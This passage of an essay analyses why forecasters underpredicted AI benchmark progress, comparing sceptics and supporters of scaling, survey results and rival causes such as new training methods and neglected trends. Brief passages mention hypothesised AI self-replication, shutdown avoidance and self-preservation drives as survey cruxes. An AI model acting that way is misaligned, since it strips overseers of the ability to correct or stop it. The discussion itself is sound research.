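(0.3 × 5) / (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 68%

The group would look more than twice as unreliable as it is. People also remember striking successes, and Kokotajlo's forecast would get far less attention if it had been mediocre, so the bias need not be equal on both sides.

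The speakers also choose their own tasks. Marcus picked tasks he thought machines did badly, and his bet with Brundage leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the outcome would not depend on advances in hardware. Chollet built his own benchmark around what he saw as language models' weak point. Amodei chose programming, where his company's products do well. We can infer little from their accuracy on these tasks about how they would have forecast MATH or MMLU, for which none of the nine statements gives a number.

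People often disagree about the outcome as well. Kokotajlo wrote that developers would train nothing substantially bigger in 2024. The outside grader ranked this among his most impressive predictions, while Collier counted it as wrong because companies had trained some bigger models. Marcus has claimed that all seven of his predictions for 2024 were correct. One was that there would be no massive advance, which depends on whether o3, which OpenAI announced that December, was one. Another was that there would be seven to ten GPT-4-level models, which would be wrong if there were more than ten. His list is not in the table because he and his critics disagree on the score.

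Even formal terms do not always prevent disputes over whether a prediction came true. In June 2022 Alexander bet a reader that image generators would learn to combine objects and attributes correctly within three years. Three months later he published "I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months". Readers disputed his claim, and he eventually published a second post, "Now I Really Won That AI Bet".

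### Scoring whole collections

Some people have scored every prediction in a defined set, which at least stops the grader from picking only the famous ones. Taylor's review gives verdicts on twelve statements about 2025. One was correct (Marcus's), one was partly correct, and ten were false, though she called one of those close. Nine of the ten false predictions overestimated AI. The other was her own, from 2023, and underestimated how well language models would handle a word puzzle. AI Digest's survey, which asked all respondents the same questions about 2025, shows no such pattern. Taylor suggests that her set leans towards overestimates because people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI.

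People who forecast AI progress closely can still underestimate it. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that a prediction made that January about the length of software tasks AI could complete looked clearly too conservative by early March. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Errors like these rarely enter the public argument about who was wrong.

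State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) covers a longer period. The report is an annual review of the industry that makes predictions each year and grades them later. Of the 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024, 31 were hits, eight were partial hits and 20 were misses, a hit rate of 53% counting only full hits. The ten from 2025 did worse, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The publishers grade their own predictions, but they rightly point out that someone who predicted every year that nothing unusual would happen would score well without knowing anything about AI.

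Graders can allow for this by scoring difficulty as well as correctness. The grader of Kokotajlo's scenario borrowed a method that the research firm Arb had used on science-fiction writers. Each prediction's score is its correctness, from 0 to 2, multiplied by its difficulty, from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 and Isaac Asimov 2.50. The grader calls the comparison somewhat unfair, since Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average. Difficulty is also judged afterwards, when a development that once seemed unlikely can look like an obvious trend.

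The largest collection of predictions covers one sceptic, Gary Marcus. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt (2026) took 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's newsletter posts and had Claude and ChatGPT grade them against the evidence as of March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and did best on specific technical criticisms. Drawing on so many posts avoids selecting only his famous statements. But many of the technical criticisms describe faults that existing systems already have, and someone can be good at finding those and still forecast the next system badly.

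Automatic grading is also less reliable than a figure of 2,218 might suggest. The grader of Kokotajlo's scenario repeated the work with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, without web search. The model found 29 predictions, of which 23 were valid, and its correctness scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale of 0 to 2. It also graded a prediction about 2030, whose outcome was not yet known. Newer models probably do better. A commenter on Taylor's review proposed collecting the benchmark predictions of about a hundred prominent people and scoring them automatically, so that sceptics and supporters would be graded the same way. Nobody appears to have done this, so there seems to be no figure for a prominent supporter comparable to Marcus's.

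## Whether beliefs shape forecasts or only accompany them

Among the named researchers whose predictions turned out wrong, the sceptics expected too little and the supporters too much. This pattern would appear if researchers derived their forecasts from a theory of scaling. But people who expect little from AI for some other reason may also find sceptical theories attractive, which would produce the same pattern.

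### How doubt about scaling could lower a forecast

The simplest way a belief could shape a forecast is by setting a ceiling. A forecaster who thinks language models will stall at 40% on a test won't forecast more than 40% for any year. A crowd that shared her view would expect gains to shrink from year to year. On MATH, the Hypermind forecasters instead expected growing gains of about 6, 8, 10 and 21 points in successive years. Some of them may have expected a plateau, but their median shows no sign of one.

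A forecaster may instead think that progress depends on an invention. Suppose she expects the best score to stay at 20% until somebody finds a better method, which would raise it to 70%, and she gives the invention a one-in-ten chance each year. The probability that it has not arrived after *n* years is 0.9ⁿ, which is 53% after six years and 48% after seven, so her median forecast stays at 20% for six years and then jumps to 70%. If the invention came next year, her median forecast would be far too low, although she never doubted that the invention would come. The neuroscientist Gates interviewed reasoned roughly this way about general AI, as did the panellists who said the Millennium problems required new architectures.

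Other doubters may have no theory of what neural networks lack, but they distrust trend lines. They think past gains are a poor guide to future ones, so they stay close to the latest result. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes an AI expert who objected that trends "cannot be used to predict the future" and added that anyone who extended the shrinking of computer chips indefinitely would end up with transistors smaller than physics allows. The Hypermind forecast for MMLU in 2023, only five points above the existing record, fits this kind of caution, but it also fits simple inattention.

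Researchers who doubt scaling may still forecast the same benchmark scores as believers if, like LeCun, they give little weight to what benchmarks show, but they would give later dates for HLMI. A survey that asked for both forecasts could therefore distinguish them from researchers who assume that scaling has a ceiling.

If beliefs shape forecasts, they should also raise the forecasts of people who expect fast progress. Three AI Futures Project staff members in the survey on 2025 seem to fit. Relative to other forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen had their weakest results on RE-Bench and Jonas Vollmer had his on SWE-bench Verified, and in each case they had expected more progress than occurred. They did well on Cybench, where the crowd's forecast was too low. Vollmer still finished 10th of 413, Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Only staff who agreed to publish their names are included,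 so these three may be the more successful ones, and their forecasts could have leaned high for reasons other than theory.

### Whether the forecast comes before the theory

Forecasts could also shape theoretical beliefs. Someone with a vague sense that AI is moving slowly may adopt a theory that explains why. The interviewees who told Gates "never" because they couldn't see general AI coming from current progress were reporting an impression of AI's pace more than explaining what it lacks.

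This reading is less plausible for the public sceptics, whose theories came before their predictions. Marcus had expected a wall since 2012, and Bender and Koller used arithmetic to illustrate a thesis they already held. Something earlier may still have shaped both their theories and their predictions.

For less committed forecasters, beliefs and forecasts probably influence each other. Eli Lifland's belief in bottlenecks had moved his date for advanced AI later, and the MATH result then helped move it earlier. A single survey would have shown that his belief and forecast agreed, but not which had influenced the other.

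### Whether background produces both

A researcher's subfield, employer or region might also produce both her scepticism and her slow forecasts. Suppose a trait has a correlation of *a* with the belief and *b* with the forecast. If the trait is the only thing connecting them, the correlation between belief and forecast is

r = a × b

In Gates's interviews, the correlation between working in computer vision and doubting that general AI would arrive was 0.33 in size, stronger than any link between a personal trait and an opinion in the 2022 metasurvey. If a trait were that strongly correlated with both belief and forecast, it would produce a correlation of only about 0.11 between them, which a survey of 327 people would miss about half the time. Several traits together could produce a larger correlation, and crude measurements make all these links look weaker than they are. Still, if sceptics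 turned out to forecast much slower progress than believers, none of the usual demographic splits would explain the difference well on its own.

Knowledge of the newest models may influence forecasts more than theoretical beliefs do, but researchers have measured it less. Superforecasters who had not heard of Minerva gave low probabilities to high scores on the MATH benchmark, and the median forecast for FrontierMath scores rose sharply after OpenAI announced o3. In both cases, news about one model could have changed a forecast without changing anyone's theoretical beliefs.

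Field's survey covers employment and familiarity with arguments about AI risk, but not familiarity with new models. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 answered. They rated nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Field based the statements on objections that the language model Claude extracted from 42 of Gates's interviews.

Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, which Field defined as systems better than the best human scientists at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research. The average rating was 2.40 among academics and 2.29 among people in industry, so the survey gives no sign that academics are more doubtful about current methods. AI safety researchers averaged 3.57.

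These groups were very small. Field's reported averages are all multiples of 1/7 for the safety researchers and 1/14 for industry, which suggests groups of seven and fourteen people. With so few people, the true average for academics could be more than half a point above or below the one for industry.

Field found that the experts' opinions formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation. The first group generally knew less about AI safety research. For example, 41% of respondents who didn't know the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors)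 agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who did.

Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the literature rather than disagreement with it. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers also came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey, so they were probably already both familiar with the arguments and concerned. The link is also weak where Field reports a coefficient. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, had a correlation of −0.23 with the opinion that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

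Field defines the clusters by the five opinions with the strongest correlations, and the statement about existing paradigms is not among them. In this sample, then, a researcher's view of AI risk poorly predicted whether she thought current methods could reach AGI.

### Whether answers express membership of a camp

Michael and colleagues suspected that some answers in their metasurvey signalled which side of a dispute a respondent was on. If forecasts did the same, people would resist opposing arguments and change their forecasts mainly when their own side did. The Forecasting Research Institute observed something like this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

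In April and May 2023 it brought together eleven people who were concerned about an existential catastrophe from AI and eleven who were not. Such a catastrophe would mean human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation could not recover. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and debating, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

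From start to finish, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they stayed so far apart. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the greater attention policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4's release.

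The institute also asked participants to find cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of participants was 22.7 percentage points apart, and the institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow that gap, on average, to 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5%.

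A question can matter to one person and still do little to settle the argument. In the institute's illustration, a concerned participant starts at 25% and identifies an event with a 20% chance. Her forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not, so she would most likely move slightly away from the sceptics.

For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their peers would change their minds. The institute thinks the more likely explanation is that participants would treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence, though one would also expect this result if people forecast as members of a camp.

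These sceptics doubted that AI would be dangerous, but they gave a 90% chance that it would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. Progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux, so the two groups could agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about the danger this century.

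The sceptics also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps less than the concerned group did. They started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the harm that more intelligent species have done to less intelligent ones. If superforecasters reason about benchmarks in the same way, their low forecasts may reflect distrust of theory more than a theoretical belief that scaling will fail. Membership of a camp also explains their forecasts poorly, because most of them had no career at stake in the dispute over neural networks.

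### Forecasters with one big idea

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied whether reliance on a single theory makes people worse forecasters. Over many years he asked political professionals for the probability of events up to five years ahead, such as a peaceful end to apartheid in South Africa. He also used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between "hedgehogs", who explain as much as they can with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. He took the names from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. According to Kay, people who agreed that the most common error in decision-making is abandoning good ideas too quickly counted as hedgehogs. Foxes said they could usually see how both sides of a conflict might be right.

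Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post on Tetlock's book, gives scores on a measure where the average expert is at zero and higher is better:

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's trend | 0.035 |
| Best statistical models | 0.070 |

The best foxes' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' forecasts explained less than 7%. Comparing one group's best with the other's worst exaggerates the typical difference between the groups. Both did much worse than the best statistical models, which explained 47% on average.

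Other researchers found a much weaker relationship in later tournaments. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, tested 743 volunteers on 199 geopolitical questions over two years and asked them whether they were more like a fox or a hedgehog. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, report a correlation of 0.09 between being a hedgehog and making larger errors in that study, and 0.08 in their own analysis of tournament data with a longer questionnaire. They count neither as significant. For Tetlock's original study they give 0.35 in a table and 0.30 in the text, although he measured calibration (how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies), not overall accuracy.

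Some of the difference comes from poor measurement. The longer questionnaire had a reliability of 0.31, and dividing the correlation of 0.08 by the square root of the reliability raises it to about 0.14. That would still explain only 2% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 9% to 12% in Tetlock's study. His forecasters were also professionals with reputations to defend, whereas the later ones had volunteered for a contest in which they saw their scores. Prominent AI researchers are probably more like Tetlock's group.

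Tetlock found no significant difference in accuracy between experts on the left and the right, though moderates did somewhat better than extremists. By analogy, sceptics about scaling need not forecast worse than supporters, but people on either side who derive everything from one view of scaling might. Musk's date for superhuman AI and LeCun's claim about the table would be examples from opposite sides.

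Tetlock's hedgehogs, the forecasters who relied on one big theory, did worse in their own field than outside it. This would be a reason to distrust AI specialists with strong theories, but the AI experts in the 2022 tournament forecast benchmarks better than the superforecasters did. Nobody is known to have given those experts Tetlock's questionnaire, so they may have been foxes, the forecasters who draw on many ideas.

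In his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) described political advisers who explained away their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union and were never corrected. Benchmark forecasters can learn within a year that they were wrong, and the Hypermind crowd came much closer on MATH on its second attempt. Researchers who name a date for HLMI get no such correction, so theory may have a more lasting influence on those dates than on benchmark forecasts.

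### Designs that could separate cause from company

Researchers could follow the same people over time, measuring their scepticism *s* and their forecasts *f* in each round. They could then estimate

f₂ = α + βf₁ + γs₁

s₂ = α′ + β′s₁ + γ′f₁

where the subscripts are the rounds. If scepticism shapes forecasts, people who are more sceptical in the first round should lower their forecasts by the second, relative to others who started from the same forecast, so γ would be negative. If slow forecasts lead people to sceptical theories, γ′ would be negative instead.

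Region and training seldom change between survey rounds, so they are unlikely to explain by themselves why one person's forecast changed, though they may affect how she reacts to news. A new model could change both her belief and her forecast in the same month, so the rounds would have to be close together. The LEAP panel is closest to this design because it has repeated a question from its first wave, but that question was about AI's effect on society. The 2019 re-survey of 49 researchers did not ask about scaling.

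An experiment would deal with shared causes more directly. The organisers could show everyone the latest benchmark scores, and show a random half evidence of how much past gains owed to scale. If they didn't show everyone the scores, the evidence might raise forecasts simply by informing people of a recent record. If the evidence raised belief in scaling by half a point on a five-point scale and raised forecasts by four percentage points, the implied effect would be eight percentage points per point of belief, assuming the evidence changed forecasts only by changing that belief.

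An experiment would need about 175 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Mellers and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament large enough for this, randomly assigning 1,593 people to nine conditions of about 177 each in its first year. One group's training included looking for persistent trends and extrapolating them, averaging estimates, and avoiding common errors. Its members forecast more accurately than people without training, but the gain can't be attributed to trend extrapolation alone.

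The choice of evidence would matter. Tetlock tried to open experts' minds by showing them alternative scenarios, but hedgehogs dismissed the ones that didn't fit their theories, and foxes became less accurate. If firm sceptics about scaling dismissed the evidence in the same way, their forecasts would not change, even if those forecasts came from their theory.

Field's experiment comes close to testing whether beliefs shape forecasts. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four readings. One was an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which extrapolates trends in computing power and algorithms, and another was a news article used as a control. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their opinions shifted slightly towards concern about AI risk, but the shifts were not statistically significant.

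Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, a comparison of final ratings between two texts would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which is larger than a short reading is likely to produce. Field's before-and-after ratings would detect somewhat smaller effects. He asked for agreement with statements rather than dated forecasts, so even a clear shift in agreement would not have shown whether forecasts changed too.

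Other studies have changed forecasts without isolating the effect of a belief. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts about biological risk converged after participants saw the results of a laboratory trial and one another's forecasts. Because participants saw both, the comparison cannot show which one changed their forecasts.

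*Anticipating AI*, a registered study, randomly assigned individuals to different conditions to study beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning. Its intervention was due to end on 30 September 2026. The researchers are keeping the design and outcomes private until they finish, so that participants do not learn about them. The title suggests that the study will measure what people choose to learn, and it may or may not also collect forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

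## How much of the underprediction such beliefs can explain

No experiment has yet settled whether doubt about scaling lowers people's forecasts. But if we assume it does, we can work out how much of a group's error it could produce. That depends on what share of the forecasters are sceptics, how large the sceptics' errors are, and how large everyone else's are.

### The accounting

Count an error as the result minus the forecast, so that a positive error means underprediction. Suppose that a share *s* of the forecasters are sceptics with a mean error of *A*, and that the rest have a mean error of *B*. The mean error of the whole group is

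E = sA + (1 − s)B

If the sceptics had forecast like everyone else, the mean error would have been *B*. Their doubt therefore adds E − B = s(A − B), and its share of the total is

share = s(A − B) / [sA + (1 − s)B]

In an invented example, the best system scores 60 on a test, sceptics forecast 20 and the others forecast 30, so their errors are A = 40 and B = 30 points. If half the forecasters are sceptics, the mean error is 35 points, and the sceptics' extra error accounts for 5 of those points, or about 14%. If 83% are sceptics, the mean error is 38.3 points, and their extra error accounts for 8.3 of them, or about 22%.

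The median changes more abruptly than the mean. If sceptics are just under half the group, the median forecast is 30, the same as with no sceptics, so their doubt explains none of its error. If they are a clear majority, the median is 20 and misses by 40 points instead of 30, so their doubt explains 25% of the error. Real forecasts vary within each camp and overlap between them, so a real median would fall gradually from 30 towards 20 as the share of sceptics grew, and would usually stay close to the mean.

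In the survey by Michael and colleagues, about half of respondents denied that a text-only model could understand language, and 83% rejected the scaling statement. The two values of *s* correspond to these narrow and wide counts of sceptics.

The wider definition adds milder sceptics, many of whom thought the field had just taken a significant step towards AGI. They would probably forecast more like the believers, so including them raises the estimate less than the formula first suggests. If the additional 33% forecast 28 in the example instead of 20, the share explained would be about 16%, not 22%.

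Under the formula, doubt could explain at most 1 − B/A of the error (25% in the example), even if every forecaster were a sceptic. For doubt to explain half of the mean error, the sceptics' error would have to be three times the others' if sceptics were half the group, and 2.2 times the others' if they were 83% of it.

### What the real cases suggest about the sceptics' extra error

Nobody has measured *A* and *B* for the same test, but the MATH forecasts from Steinhardt's contest allow a rough calculation. The Hypermind crowd represents forecasters without the doubt. The sceptic is someone who expected no progress beyond the 2021 record of 6.9%. Expecting no progress is about the largest error that doubt could have caused. The table applies the formula to the forecasts made in 2021, with an assumed best score for 2025 of 90%, the level Steinhardt used for expert performance.

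| Date forecast | Best score | Crowd's error (B) | Error if expecting no progress (A) | Share explained, s = 0.50 | Share explained, s = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 50.3% | 37.6 | 43.4 | 7% | 11% |
| June 2023 | 69.6% | 48.6 | 62.7 | 13% | 19% |
| June 2025 | 90% (assumed) | 38.0 | 83.1 | 37% | 50% |

The share rises with the length of the forecast because the crowd expected MATH scores to climb eventually and this extreme sceptic did not. Few real sceptics would have kept to that view, since many expected better methods to arrive, and anybody who forecast again in later years would have seen Minerva's result. For forecasts one or two years ahead, a belief in a ceiling could add little to the underprediction, because the crowd already expected so little progress.

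The gap between superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament is larger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports both groups' probabilities for four AI results. One way to measure the error in a probability *p* is surprise, log₂(1/p), which is zero when the forecaster was certain of the event and rises by one each time the probability halves. Averaged over the four results, the surprise was 3.75 for the superforecasters and 2.24 for the experts.

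If we treat the superforecasters as sceptics and the experts as non-sceptics, and assume that doubt about scaling caused the whole gap between their forecasts, then doubt would explain 25% of the average surprise in a group that was half sceptics and 36% in a group that was 83% sceptics. These assumptions favour doubt as an explanation, because part of the gap may exist because the experts knew more about the newest models.

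Both calculations assume that doubt does not affect *B*, but generalists may borrow the doubts of specialists. If the generalists' error would have been B₀ without the sceptics' influence, the share that doubt explains, directly and through borrowing, becomes (E − B₀)/E. For the MATH forecast of June 2022, the share would rise from 7–11% to 12–16% if the crowd gave the sceptics' view a weight of one quarter. If the crowd gave equal weight to the sceptics' view and its own judgement, the share would be 21–25%.

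For forecasts one or two years ahead, doubt about scaling probably explains between about 5% and 35% of the underprediction. This range is inferred from these figures, as no published study gives one. The low end reflects how far off the generalists' forecasts were. If real sceptics had forecast halfway between the crowd's prediction and no progress, their doubt would have explained only 4% to 6% of the error on MATH in 2022. The high end allows for the possibility that generalists borrowed specialists' doubts, and that theory caused the whole gap between the tournament's two groups. The lower half seems more likely, because in the tournament the generalists forecast less progress than the specialists whose doubts they might have borrowed.

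The range applies to groups in which at least half are sceptics, such as language researchers in 2022. For the crowds that entered the contests, *s* is unknown and may have been much smaller. For forecasts four or more years ahead, such beliefs could explain well over 35% of the underprediction if many sceptics expected a lasting ceiling.

### Rival explanations in the same accounting

Any other cause also explains a share (E − E₀)/E of the error, where E₀ is now the estimated error that would have remained without that cause. The shares can add up to more than 100%, because fixing any one of several mistakes may be enough to correct a forecast.

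The crowd's MMLU forecast for June 2023 was 13.9 points too low. Steinhardt's more cautious extrapolation of the trend gave 85%, which was off by 1.4 points, so neglecting the trend could explain about 90% of the crowd's error. A reader of *AI forecasting two years in* asked whether the crowd's figure included old forecasts that people had never updated, which would be a simpler kind of neglect.

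The same explanation fails on MATH a year earlier, when the trend was nearly flat. Trends can also lead to overprediction. In May 2025, the Epoch AI analyst said he expected the best FrontierMath score to clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and he thought 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. The best score was 40.7%. He believes he read too much into the sudden jump with o3.

**Unexpected spending on computing power.** A forecaster may believe that scaling works and still underestimate how much scaling companies will pay for. Suppose that a score rises by *b* points for each doubling of computing power, and that *d* doublings take place, while the forecaster expected b′ points and d′ doublings. Her error is

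bd − b′d′ = b(d − d′) + d′(b − b′)

The first term comes from computing power she did not foresee, and the second from her doubt about what more computing power would achieve. If she expected two doublings worth eight points each, and there were four worth ten points each, she would underpredict by 24 points. Doubt would account for 4 of those points, or 8 if the two-point difference per doubling were counted for all four doublings instead of only the two she expected. The two terms can also be connected, since someone who thinks larger models will disappoint may expect companies to stop paying for them.

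Steinhardt found that the rise in MMLU scores in the second year came mainly from scaling up. GPT-4 set the record from a prompt with five sample questions and no extra training for the test. Forecasters could have underpredicted this rise because they expected less computing power or because they expected less from it. Steinhardt's contest also asked two questions about how much computing power different countries and organisations would use, but he left them out of the review in *AI forecasting one year in*. Individual answers to those questions could show which explanation applies to the people who forecast low scores.

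The survey on 2025 gives some evidence against a large role for money. Its forecasters underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue by nearly half, yet their median benchmark forecasts were mostly close. This evidence is limited because revenue is not the same as spending on computing power.

**New training methods** could account for the entire miss on MATH in 2022. Google reported in its Minerva paper that PaLM, the general model from which it built Minerva, scored 8.8% with 540 billion parameters. Further training on mathematical text raised the score to 33.6%, and having the model answer each problem many times and taking the most common answer raised it to 50.3%. If Google had only made its general model bigger, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

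Scale still mattered once the method existed, since an 8-billion-parameter version of Minerva with the same kind of training scored only 14.1%. Someone who said in 2021 that larger models alone would not solve MATH was therefore close to right about the method, but would still have forecast far too low a score by underestimating how soon researchers would find what else was needed.

A new method may also explain the much smaller underprediction in 2023. Steinhardt credits about 8 points of that year's gain to training the model on its own correct solutions, although OpenAI meant this step only to teach it to write its working on separate lines. He cites earlier work in which a similar technique raised scores on school word problems from 74% to 82%. Without those 8 points, the record would have been about 62%, and the crowd's forecast of about 64% would have been too high.

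**Low starting scores.** Scores on a new test often move slowly near zero and quickly in the middle. Suppose that a system's ability *x* improves in equal steps and that its score is

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Starting from 6.9%, three one-unit steps raise the score to 17%, 35% and then 60%. A forecaster who expects one step when there are two underpredicts the score by 18 points. From a starting score of 80%, one step would add only about 12 points, so the same misjudgement of ability would produce a smaller forecast error.

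In the comments on Steinhardt's first review, a reader pointed out that only a few systems had tried MATH when the contest opened, which was a reason to make wide forecasts. He cited LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who had used that rise as a guide would have been nearly right about MATH. The reader admitted that he was making the point after the fact, and nobody in the discussion had collected enough benchmarks to show how often such jumps happen.

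Showing forecasters the latest score can also pull their forecasts down. A Hypermind contestant thought the platform's charts of current results anchored poorly informed forecasters too low. But a low starting figure doesn't always produce a low forecast. In the survey on 2025, some respondents reasoned from a record of 55% on SWE-bench Verified, although o3 had already reached about 71%, and the median forecast for that test was still too high.

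Forecasters often make their ranges too narrow, which makes a miss more surprising but doesn't change the median forecast. Steinhardt's median for the best MATH score in 2024 was 80.7%, and the median of the tournament's AI experts was 80%. He gave a 5% chance to scores above 97.5%, and the experts gave the same chance to scores above 95%. A year later, Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance to scores above 97.5% and a 15% chance to scores above 95%. Narrow ranges therefore explain some of the surprise in the tournament, but none of the 37.6 points by which the Hypermind median missed.

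Caution can lower the probability a forecaster gives on a yes-or-no question. In the survey on 2025, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, a 65% chance that it would do the same for autonomy, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for biological, chemical and similar threats from medium to high. All three happened. Epoch AI attributes the 30% forecast partly to doubt that models could give real help to people without expertise. That doubt is about what models can do, though not necessarily about scaling.

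The table gives a rough weight for each cause. Like the range for doubt about scaling, the weights are inferences.

| Cause | Case where it explains most | Share of that error | Weight overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about scaling | MATH, 2022 and 2023 | About 5% to 20%, more with borrowing | Small to moderate |
| Neglect of trends | MMLU, 2023 | About 90% | Large on some tests, none on MATH in 2022 |
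| Unexpected computing power | MMLU, 2023 | Not measured | Probably moderate |
| New training methods | MATH, 2022 | All of it | Large for mathematics |
| Low starting scores | MATH, 2022 | Nearly all, with hindsight | Moderate, by magnifying other mistakes |
| Caution and narrow ranges | Tournament probabilities | None of the median's error | Small |

Several of these causes may reflect doubt. A forecaster may ignore a trend because she thinks the method is about to fail, or give too little chance to a new training method because she thinks neural networks are the wrong starting point. Some of the underprediction attributed to these causes would then belong in the first row. The Hypermind crowd's forecast for MMLU, however, looked more like a result of inattention than of theory.

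### Whether underprediction shrinks when doubt is rare

If doubt about scaling caused most of the underprediction, groups with little of it should underpredict much less. A simple measure is the share of the actual rise that the median forecast anticipated:

(forecast − starting score) / (result − starting score)

A value of 100% is exact, a lower one means underprediction and a higher one means overprediction.

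| Forecasters | Test and year | Doubt about scaling in the group | Share of the rise anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd | MATH, 2022 | Unknown | 13% |
| Hypermind crowd | MATH, 2023 | Unknown | 71% |
| Hypermind crowd | MMLU, 2023 | Unknown | 26% |
| AI Digest respondents | Five benchmarks, 2025 | Probably rare | 90% on average, from 57% to 127% |
| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | Probably mixed | 27% at most |

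The forecasts for 2025 fit the prediction. Most of AI Digest's respondents expected HLMI within fifteen years, and they anticipated nearly all of the rise. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had registered her FrontierMath forecast a week before OpenAI announced o3.

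The median expert's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro seems to fit this explanation too, because the LEAP panel includes people who think language models need replacing. But forecasters without such doubts also underpredicted in early 2026. In January, Cotra forecast that by the end of the year the best AI system would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. She started from a record of about five hours, which the long-run trend would raise to somewhat less than 20, and added a little in case progress had sped up.

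A month later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. The date she forecast for has not arrived, and METR, where she now works, may not have tasks long enough to measure the figure when it does. Her other forecasts for 2026 were not all too low. She expected AI systems to solve the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several systems earned perfect scores in July.

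Others who expect fast progress also underpredicted it. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland shortened their estimated doubling time for METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. That raises expected growth over a year from about 4.5-fold to 8-fold for Kokotajlo and about 6-fold for Lifland. They wrote that AI had improved at long programming tasks faster than they expected. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher was surprised by two models in a row from each of the leading developers. He had expected an occasional large jump, but not that the next models would surprise him again.

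A belief that scaling would fail can hardly explain why these people underpredicted. Their errors look like the result of extending a trend that then steepened. The LEAP experts' error on LiveCodeBench Pro may have the same cause, so it need not be due to the sceptics among them.

Several things besides belief changed between 2022 and 2025, and any of them could have made the later forecasts more accurate:

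- Forecasters had learned from the earlier misses.
- AI Digest's respondents followed AI closely, and many answered after the announcement of o3, which had closed more than half of the eventual gap on FrontierMath.
- The pace itself may have been easier to forecast. No single release in 2025 multiplied a record sevenfold on the day the forecasts came due.
- A forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified could not have been more than 12 points too low, whereas the forecast for MATH in 2022 had almost the whole scale above it.

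The scores also changed meaning while people were forecasting them. According to Epoch AI, the maintainers of OSWorld altered most of its tasks in July 2025. On FrontierMath, the starting figure of about 25% came from OpenAI's test of o3, but the final result came from Epoch AI, whose best figure for o3 was 18.7%. In each survey, the results on every benchmark also came from the same few leading models, so five good forecasts for 2025 provide much less evidence than five independent ones would.

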